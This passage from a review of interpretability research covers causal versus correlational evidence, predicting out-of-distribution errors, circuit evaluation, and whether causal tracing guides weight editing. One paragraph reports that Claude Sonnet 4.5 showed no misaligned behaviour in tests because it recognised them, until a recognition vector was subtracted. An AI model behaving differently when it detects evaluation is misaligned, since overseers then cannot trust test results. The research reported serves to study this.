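Penalising complicated maps also makes sense, because the map is part of what we need to make predictions. The Pythia results support a penalty too, since simpler maps worked once the model had learned the task. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers faced the same question with probes, which can learn a task themselves if they are powerful enough. To address it, researchers tested how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, and measured the total length of the description. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never resolved this debate. Even the total length depends on how we choose to write the description, and a penalty chosen after seeing the scores could favour almost any candidate.

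Testing on new inputs has the strongest support, because it doesn't assume that information takes a particular form. It also exposes maps that work by memorising examples. However, the inputs must be new in a way that is relevant to the claim. Random Pythia models passed with new sentences and failed only with new names. A test of a claim about the order of names should therefore use names that the map hasn't seen.

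Testing on new inputs still may not single out one algorithm. In the task about "A and B" or "B and C", both algorithms scored nearly 100% on test swaps that the non-linear maps hadn't seen. To choose between them, researchers would need evidence about which quantities later parts of the network normally use.

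## Do causal findings predict behaviour on new inputs better than correlations do?

Most experiments so far predict what a network will do when someone changes its internals, but people usually use models unmodified, on prompts that nobody has tested.

Anyone with the network can run it on a new prompt and read the output, so a prediction is useful only when we need to know something that output doesn't show. For example, we may want to know whether the model's answer is right, or how the model will respond to a whole class of inputs before we release it.

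Causal findings should predict behaviour on new inputs better than correlations do, because if a new kind of input changes an activation that the behaviour depends on, the behaviour will usually change too. In the invented example from the first section, an activation h was usually 1 when the model refused, but the refusals didn't depend on it. If people wrote in another language, h might stay at 0 on all their prompts while the model still refused the harmful ones, and h would then no longer predict refusals.

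### Checking an answer without an answer key

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They tried to predict whether the model's answers were right on five tasks:

- finding the name that isn't repeated, as in the sentence about John and Mary
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
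- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter, when asked which book a passage comes from

They then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't change how the task is done. For example, they used the names of ancient Chinese poets, which cut the model's accuracy on the first task from 98% to 83%. They also added a fifth option to the exam questions that read "The correct answer is A".

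Earlier research had proposed an algorithm for at least part of each task. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model represents the algorithm's main variable. For the names, this variable is the position of the answer, first or second. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses it in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its activations that represents the position.
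2. Copy that part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the model now picks the name in the expected position. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new prompt was right.

The expected position can come from the model's own answer, so the method doesn't need an answer key.

The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the same activations. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, the method predicts that the network will make a mistake.

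Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that need no causal findings. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own output. The other uses a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones based on the activations at the prompt's last token. They also trained the same kind of probe on the activations that represent the causal variable.

They scored every method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On familiar prompts, the causal methods had no consistent advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the names, compared with 0.935 for confidence, but on the prices it scored 0.907 and the last-token probe scored 0.955. The differences were larger on the altered prompts:

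| Change to the prompts | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: unusual examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
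| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered versions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. It was also less affected by harder prompts. Each city prompt included two worked examples. With examples about cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. Switching to cities in Suriname lowered the model's accuracy to 72% and the confidence score to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

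Counterfactual simulation runs extra experiments on every new prompt, though, so its lead over the probes might come from that extra work. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on the causal variable and on the last token. In six of the ten tests, the causal variable was somewhere other than the last token, and the probe on the causal variable scored higher in all six, by 0.11 on average. In the other four tests, the causal variable was at the last token, and the scores were almost identical. So a causal finding can show where to look for a correlation that will hold on new inputs.

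Causal findings don't always predict behaviour on new inputs better than correlations do. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the names task, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.665, while a probe on the activations left after removing that variable scored 0.749. Some representations in early layers also had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

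### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

A causal finding can also be accurate on average but predict the model's errors poorly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When the other heads' outputs were replaced by averages, the circuit kept about 96% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names. It agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right name.

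Three circuits that other researchers found with automated methods had the same problem. They matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's mistakes. A circuit that always gave the right name would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its mistakes, so agreement on correct answers is a weak test.

The missing influences were inside the network. Zhang and colleagues made 63 additions, each restoring an omitted head at a particular position in the sentence. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. Agreement on these mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

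Counterfactual simulation avoids this weakness because it runs the whole model on the new prompt. It tests whether the right value reaches the right place. It can detect a mistake without identifying the component that caused it, but a circuit used in place of the model has to include that component.

### Two rules that agree in training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, make the opposite case, that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs without causing it. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

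- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and no closing bracket comes before its partner.

Every training string satisfied either both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()(", so a model could label them all correctly using either rule. The out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but weren't nested.

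All 270 models correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the kinds seen in training, but they differed on out-of-distribution strings. Sixty-six labelled all of these true, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule requires. Most of the others were in between.

Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the rule in the models' attention, using only familiar strings. They call a position a violation if more closing than opening brackets have appeared by that point. The third position of "())(" is a violation, and a nested string has none. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string separated violations from other positions by attending more to one kind than to the other. If a head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings with both kinds of position, the researchers predicted that the model would follow the nesting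 rule.

Having such a head predicted behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings well among the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with such a head, 96% labelled most OOD strings by the nesting rule. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so this sign missed the other 32%.

On models left out of the fitting, the models' size and training settings alone predicted better than the head, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85. But when the researchers tested models with a combination of depth and training settings that they had left out entirely, size and training settings scored only 0.54, close to chance, while the head still scored 0.73.

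They also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", because "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

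Here the sign was a head that attends to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-auxiliary rule on the new sentences. But the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models followed it, so knowing whether a model had the head improved the forecast only modestly.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models used these heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This removes the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the model intact.

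The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as we would expect if they used the pattern. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise attend to the non-violating positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation. Both types were about equally good signs that a model followed the rule, even though the sign-matching heads made models follow it less. Removing heads one at a time gave the same result.

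This finding applies only to heads sorted by their behaviour on the OOD strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecast, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types, though a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the OOD strings. So the heads behind the forecast did not generally suppress the rule. Heads identified on the OOD strings, including the suppressing ones, were still almost as reliable a sign of nesting (94% of models with any such head followed the rule).

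In the question-forming models, the heads' pattern slightly predicted the rule, but ablating the heads changed rule-following on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

The ablations also raise a problem for causal findings, since effects on familiar inputs may not predict effects on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on the OOD strings. The correlation between the effects on familiar and OOD strings was 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. Still, a researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on other inputs.

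### How both results can hold

Huang and colleagues compared answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues compared different models. Training can give a model both a rule and an attention pattern, and the pattern then predicts the rule even if the model doesn't use the pattern. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where red hair predicts how well people tolerate some painkillers even though dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change their tolerance.

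They conjecture either that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that the heads work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on others. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay, a training setting that tends to prune unused parts of a network, made the heads more common.

Another part of the study does seem to involve a leftover from training. Eighteen one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, labelled an OOD string true whenever it began with an opening bracket. This rule would have failed on half of the familiar strings that should be false, so the models must have suppressed it there. Many other one-layer models appeared to use the rule for a time during training. A leftover can therefore determine the output on new inputs even if it has no visible effect on familiar ones.

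The evidence we need depends on the question. To choose between trained models before release, we only need a pattern that reliably accompanies the rule we want. To decide whether removing an attention head will make a model follow that rule, we need to ablate the head on the kind of input we care about. To judge a single answer, it helps to know which activations the answer normally depends on.

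Each of these also needs some of the invariance that Woodward requires of causal relations. The link between a pattern and a rule has to hold in models that nobody has checked, and it weakened when the training settings were new. Li and colleagues could measure this link because they had hundreds of similar models whose behaviour they already knew, which developers of a large language model don't have.

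### Deriving a failure from a mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest where to look for failures. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a Claude Haiku model decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model tracks how many characters have passed since the last line break, partly through heads that attend from one line break to the previous one.

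When the researchers checked other kinds of text, they found that in records of code changes these heads sometimes attended to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would upset the count, and it did. The heads attended to both the marker and the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line properly.

Almost any odd insertion might have had the same effect, so the researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line usually remained the most likely prediction. A few strings, mostly from code, such as ">>" and "||", disrupted the prediction much more. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention caused more disruption.

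This is good evidence that the explanation was right about something beyond the original experiments. The prediction required both causal and correlational knowledge, since the researchers had to identify the important heads and then observe what else those heads respond to. But this is a single success, and we would need to know how many other such predictions failed to judge how far to trust them.

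Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on out-of-distribution inputs, because people can interpret those features. The team's paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this was largely false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. The paper argues that interpretability should help developers predict which inputs will cause trouble before they release a model, and that to do this, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

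### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist. Instrumentalists think science aims to predict what we observe, not to discover what is really there. Realists think concepts such as quarks and gravity refer to real things and forces. Li and colleagues treat "hierarchical structure" as part of their own scientific model of a network, and they think predicting the network's behaviour is enough to justify it.

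The DeepMind team makes a more practical case. It has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which have objective results and stand in for a larger safety goal. Its main example is from Anthropic, where tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, without needing a full account of how the recognition works, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

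The team doubts that trying to find every mechanism is the best use of researchers' time. It doesn't deny that mechanisms are real, and it accepts that correctly predicting an experiment is a good test of understanding.

Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works has no idea when the fix will stop working, while knowing why it works gives a better sense of which changes would break it. Gao thinks this matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Christopher Potts, a co-author of Huang's paper, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people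 built.

Gao's argument is about prediction too, so an instrumentalist can accept it and ask how well mechanisms have predicted failures. The evidence is mixed. Counterfactual simulation supports Gao, but the GPT-2 circuits passed the usual causal tests and still reproduced few of the model's mistakes. A commenter on Gao's post adds that a person can't be sure of an answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network, which self-repair makes harder. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, but takes this as a reason to keep working on them.

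Most of these comparisons use simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition on much harder ones. Given a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem, entrants must predict whether it would still succeed if, say, the lengths of a triangle's sides were changed. In a trial of two correlational methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on signs of confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To try counterfactual simulation, entrants would first need to work out at least part of the algorithm the model uses to solve such problems.

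## Does locating a cause tell us where to change a model?

Activation patching sets a value during a single run, whereas editing a model's weights changes the rule that produces that value for every later input. The table for the puzzle circuit did not show what would happen if a rule changed, and patching results don't show this either. Yet researchers often use patching to choose which weights to edit, on the reasonable assumption that the place to change a behaviour is where it is caused. Several studies of how language models store facts have tested this assumption.

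### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kind of activation patching called causal tracing. It uses the same three runs as the experiment with John and Mary, but corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of changing a name. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle", and then restores the hidden state at one token and one layer to its clean value. The effect of that state is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

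Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

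They then tested this by changing weights, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one of an MLP's weight matrices as a memory that turns a key (the subject) into a value (facts about it). Suppose a tiny matrix W turns the Space Needle's key, (1, 0), into (2, 0), which leads to "Seattle", and turns another landmark's key, (0, 1), into (0, 3). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model say "Paris", perhaps (0, 5). In simplified form, it then changes the matrix like this, where k is the Space Needle's key:

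W_new = W + (v - Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 5) and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 3). But it also changes the value for a subject with the key (1, 1) from (2, 3) to (0, 8), so editing one subject can affect similar ones. The full method adjusts the update to limit this interference.

ROME worked well in GPT-2 XL, making the new answer more likely than the true one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had found the large effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

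### Comparing them fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right. They edited each fact separately at nine layers and compared the result at each layer with the tracing effect there.

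They scored tracing by the share of the lost probability that came back. They scored editing by how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised it from 0.01 to 0.90 would score 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

Tracing was not a good guide to where to edit a fact. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be edited was slightly negative, at -0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change the model's output.

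| Used to predict ROME's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone could make the failure look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer probably does badly because no later layer can carry a change from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. Much of the 94.7% may therefore reflect this one unsuitable layer.

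But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and several different goals. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the goals were:

- **Error injection:** make the model say "Sweden", as in the original task.
- **Tracing reversal:** make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
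- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make it say "Spain" even when the subject is noisy.

Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and the same target. The main remaining difference is that tracing restores activations while fact forcing trains weights, and this was enough to remove most of the connection between tracing results and editing success.

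### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers also reason in the other direction. If editing a component changes a behaviour as expected, they take this as evidence that the component is responsible for the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca.

An earlier method selected the 16 of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. It then added a vector to the output of each selected head to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that adding vectors worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence for the location.

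However, the method might have chosen poor vectors for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used fine-tuning to search for the best edit at each set of heads. At the selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. But edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits also matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, though none of those five heads had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

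Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of location. We can estimate how little from the results for single heads. If exactly one head is responsible, an edit there always works, and an edit at any other head works 5 times in 24, then a success multiplies the odds that we have found the right head by 24/5, or 4.8. For a head picked at random from the 1,024, the probability would rise from about 0.1% to 0.5%. If other evidence had already made us 50% confident, it would rise to 83%. For sets of 16 heads, where random choices often did equally well, a success should hardly change our confidence.

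A successful edit can be evidence about the place edited, but only if we know how often edits elsewhere succeed. A likely reason they succeed so often is that every head adds to the same residual stream, and later layers can respond to a useful vector whichever head it came from. As with the patch through a silent unit, the edit may work by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### Do tracing and editing measure different things?

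Hase and colleagues explain their result by saying that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can change what the model says. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but that an edit to another layer can override them.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the score for "Seattle". The score for "Paris" starts at 0, and the model gives the answer with the higher score. Noise removes all three layers' contributions.

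| Change | At layer 1 | At layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore this layer after noise | Seattle scores 1 | Seattle scores 4 |
| Delete this layer's contribution | Seattle scores 5 | Seattle scores 2 |
| Make this layer add 10 to Paris instead | Paris wins, 10 to 5 | Paris wins, 10 to 2 |

Tracing correctly identifies layer 2 as the largest contributor, so we can use it to predict what happens if we delete a layer. We can't use it to predict where to insert a new answer, because inserting one works at either layer. Training a model to erase a fact also doesn't have to work like deleting a layer. For example, layer 1 could learn to add -5 to "Seattle", which would bring the total to 0 while leaving the other two contributions in place.

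*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) provides some evidence that real models have this kind of flexibility. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg gave two models with 8 billion parameters prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Selected layers processed Merkel's name normally, while the skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

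Most facts needed several layers, often not consecutive ones. For 80.1% of facts in one model and 82.7% in the other, a different set of layers also worked. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the computation needs, which may not be where the model stores the fact. But they did not edit any weights, and they don't know whether the models use the alternative layers when nobody intervenes.

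The reply therefore plausibly explains the mismatch. But it also implies that if "the model stores this fact in layer 15" only means that tracing found a large effect there, the claim doesn't tell us which layer to edit.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Another reply is that storing a fact and retrieving it are different causal roles, and tracing can fail to distinguish them. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a restored activation also carries what earlier layers computed, so we can't tell whether a component looked up the fact or only passed it on.

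Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping weights instead of activations. (The ICLR 2026 conference version is titled *Multiple Streams of Knowledge Retrieval*.) They fine-tuned copies of four small language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned copy's weights at selected tokens or in selected components. This leaves earlier computations in place, so the experiment tests what the new weights add.

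Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, either place alone was enough. At the actor's name, the new weights "enrich" the representation with facts that the original weights can later extract. At the last token, they can "recall" the fact without that enrichment, from a name that the original weights processed.

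In the original tracing results, Meng and colleagues also found large effects near the end of the network at the last token, but considered them unsurprising because the answer has to pass through there. The grafting experiments change how we should read those effects, because they show that weights at that token can also supply the fact. In Gemma and Llama, this recall depended on late MLPs and on the matrices that write the attention heads' outputs to the residual stream. Nief reports that leaving out those matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

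The two roles are therefore real, at least for facts that a model learns during fine-tuning. Most of the training sentences followed templates, but the researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern after training Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films. Their experiments only transfer changes that training has already made, so they don't show where a new edit would work best.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested edits directly on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, they taught the models a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared fine-tuning the components found by tracing with fine-tuning the MLPs that seem to look up an athlete's sport. To find these MLPs, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

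The location of the edits greatly affected how well they lasted. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits at other locations. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at the locations identified by tracing.

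This is the best evidence that locating a mechanism can help with editing. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer to a prompt. Edits at many locations pass that test, but far fewer pass a test of whether the original fact is still in the model. In the toy model, adding -5 at layer 1 would hide "Seattle", but reading layers 2 and 3 in a different way might recover it.

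The size of the advantage varied. When the researchers changed the sport of every player of one game, most locations worked about equally well. The successful locations were also chosen partly using probes, which measure correlations, so the result supports choosing a component by its role more than by its causal score.

### How broad was the original claim?

A third reply is that the tracing results were sound but people drew too broad a conclusion from them. Tracing did help identify the kind of component and the token position to edit. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere. But people were wrong to conclude that they could use the tracing score for a particular fact to choose which layer to edit.

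Even the traced location may depend on how a sentence words the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example of three sentences linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris. Tracing points to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a sentence that begins "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and layer 20 for one that calls it an iconic structure. A few examples can't show how common this is, but a weight edit is supposed to change the answer to all such sentences, so a tracing score from one sentence is a poor basis for choosing a single layer to edit.

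The relation between tracing and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, the correlation across layers was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare layers, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that we can use tracing to choose where to edit a particular fact.

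*Moir* (2026) still edits the band of layers with the largest total tracing effect. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses layers using gradients, which estimate how small changes to the weights would affect the old and new answers. Gradients seem more sensible for editing weights because they measure something closer to the edit itself.

"The model stores this fact in layer 15" could mean that restoring an activation there brings the answer back, that deleting the layer's contribution removes the answer, that an edit there changes the answer, or that no edit elsewhere would work as well. The toy model shows that some of these can be true while others are false. If someone makes the claim without choosing between them, no experiment can count against it. When an edit fails, they can say they meant only the tracing claim, much as Sofia rejected every experiment that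 contradicted her prediction.

Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which class of interventions a claim covers and what quantity they want to estimate. For a claim about a stored fact, researchers would specify whether it covers restored activations, deleted components or changed weights, and on which prompts. A claim can cover more than the experiments that first supported it. For example, Guo and colleagues' claim about lookup layers implies that edits there will survive new question formats and retraining. This prediction makes the claim informative, and an edit that didn't last would count against it.

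## What should be shown before an explanation is called causal?

"The model stores this fact in layer 15" can express four different claims, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to distinguish such claims before testing them. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual.

### Three questions about one feature

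Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its activations tend to be high along one direction, the "sentiment feature", when a review is positive. The example is invented, except for the 92%, which comes from an illustration by Joshi and colleagues.

| Level | Question | Result that answers it | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the feature usually high on positive reviews? | A simple classifier reads the sentiment from the feature with 92% accuracy | The model uses the feature to judge reviews |
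| Intervention | Does raising the feature make "positive" more likely? | Raising it increases the average probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.6 | This is how the model judges reviews |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have called this review negative if the feature had been low? | A rerun of this review with the feature low gives "negative" | The same would happen with other reviews |

Answering the question at one level doesn't answer the question at the next. The feature could track sentiment without affecting the label, like the activation that predicted refusals but didn't cause them. Even if raising the feature changes the label, it could do so by a route the model doesn't normally use.

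### What an average can hide

An average effect doesn't tell us what happens on any particular review. Suppose researchers raise two features, A and B, one at a time, and record the probability of "positive" on four reviews:

| Review | Unedited | Feature A raised | Feature B raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complaint | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sarcastic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
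| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Features A and B both have an average effect of 0.2. Feature B raises the probability by 0.2 for every review, while feature A raises it by 0.4 for three reviews and lowers it by 0.4 for the fourth. A developer who raised feature A to make the model more generous would also make it harsher about sarcastic reviews.

McGrath and colleagues write Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the output on one input u after an intervention. The individual effect is the difference between this output and the ordinary output on u, and the average effect is the mean of these differences. Researchers usually have to compute the individual effects to get the average. For example, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures how much each attention head changes the right answer's probability on each prompt, then averages within and across datasets. Reporting how many of the individual effects are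 negative would take little extra work.

Medical researchers can't make a table like this because, as *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out, no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it. A trial could show that a drug helps on average without revealing whether it killed some patients who would have recovered untreated. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) therefore classes "no harm" as an assumption researchers may adopt, not something a trial can measure. Researchers studying a network can run each review with and without feature A and see that the feature "harms" the sarcastic one.

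### Which counterfactuals are out of reach?

Rerunning a network can therefore settle a counterfactual about a specific activation, although Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable. Their doubts come from Pearl's procedure for working one out, which has three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to infer the outside conditions.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Compute the result with the outside conditions unchanged.

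In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activations it produces for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

But the network itself is such a model. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats a simple network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variables are its inputs. Keeping the same prompt therefore completes the first step, and running the rest of the network completes the third.

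Joshi and colleagues aren't consistent about this either. They class interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence in their checklist, but as interventional evidence in the codebook for their survey of papers. In the conference abstract, they describe counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, which is different because we can find out what a model will do on an unseen prompt by running it.

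Some counterfactual questions still can't be answered, or at least have unclear answers. The first kind involves random sampling. A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and picks "A". Would the model still have picked "A" if its probability had been 0.7?

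The paper's method treats sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the model picked "A" the first time, and the logit of "A" then rises relative to that of "B" while the random numbers stay the same, the model still picks "A".

Other ways of sampling give the same probabilities but a different answer. For example, a sampler could draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick "A" if it is below 0.6. After the change, it could pick "A" if the number is above 0.3, which happens the correct 70% of the time. But only half of the draws that originally gave "A" are above 0.3, so the model would have picked "A" again with probability 0.5.

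Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can make the same predictions about every intervention but different ones about counterfactuals. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls the choice between such models arbitrary and unfalsifiable. Ravfogel and colleagues chose a causal model that adds random numbers to the logits. They kept those numbers fixed to compare what a language model wrote with what it would have written after an edit, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated text.

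*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues against defining counterfactuals in general by holding the random numbers fixed. If we take the sampling to be truly random, then what the model might have written in response to another prompt is whatever it writes when we run it on that prompt. In the example, this is "A" with probability 0.7. Researchers can avoid the dispute by measuring logits or probabilities, which the network computes before sampling.

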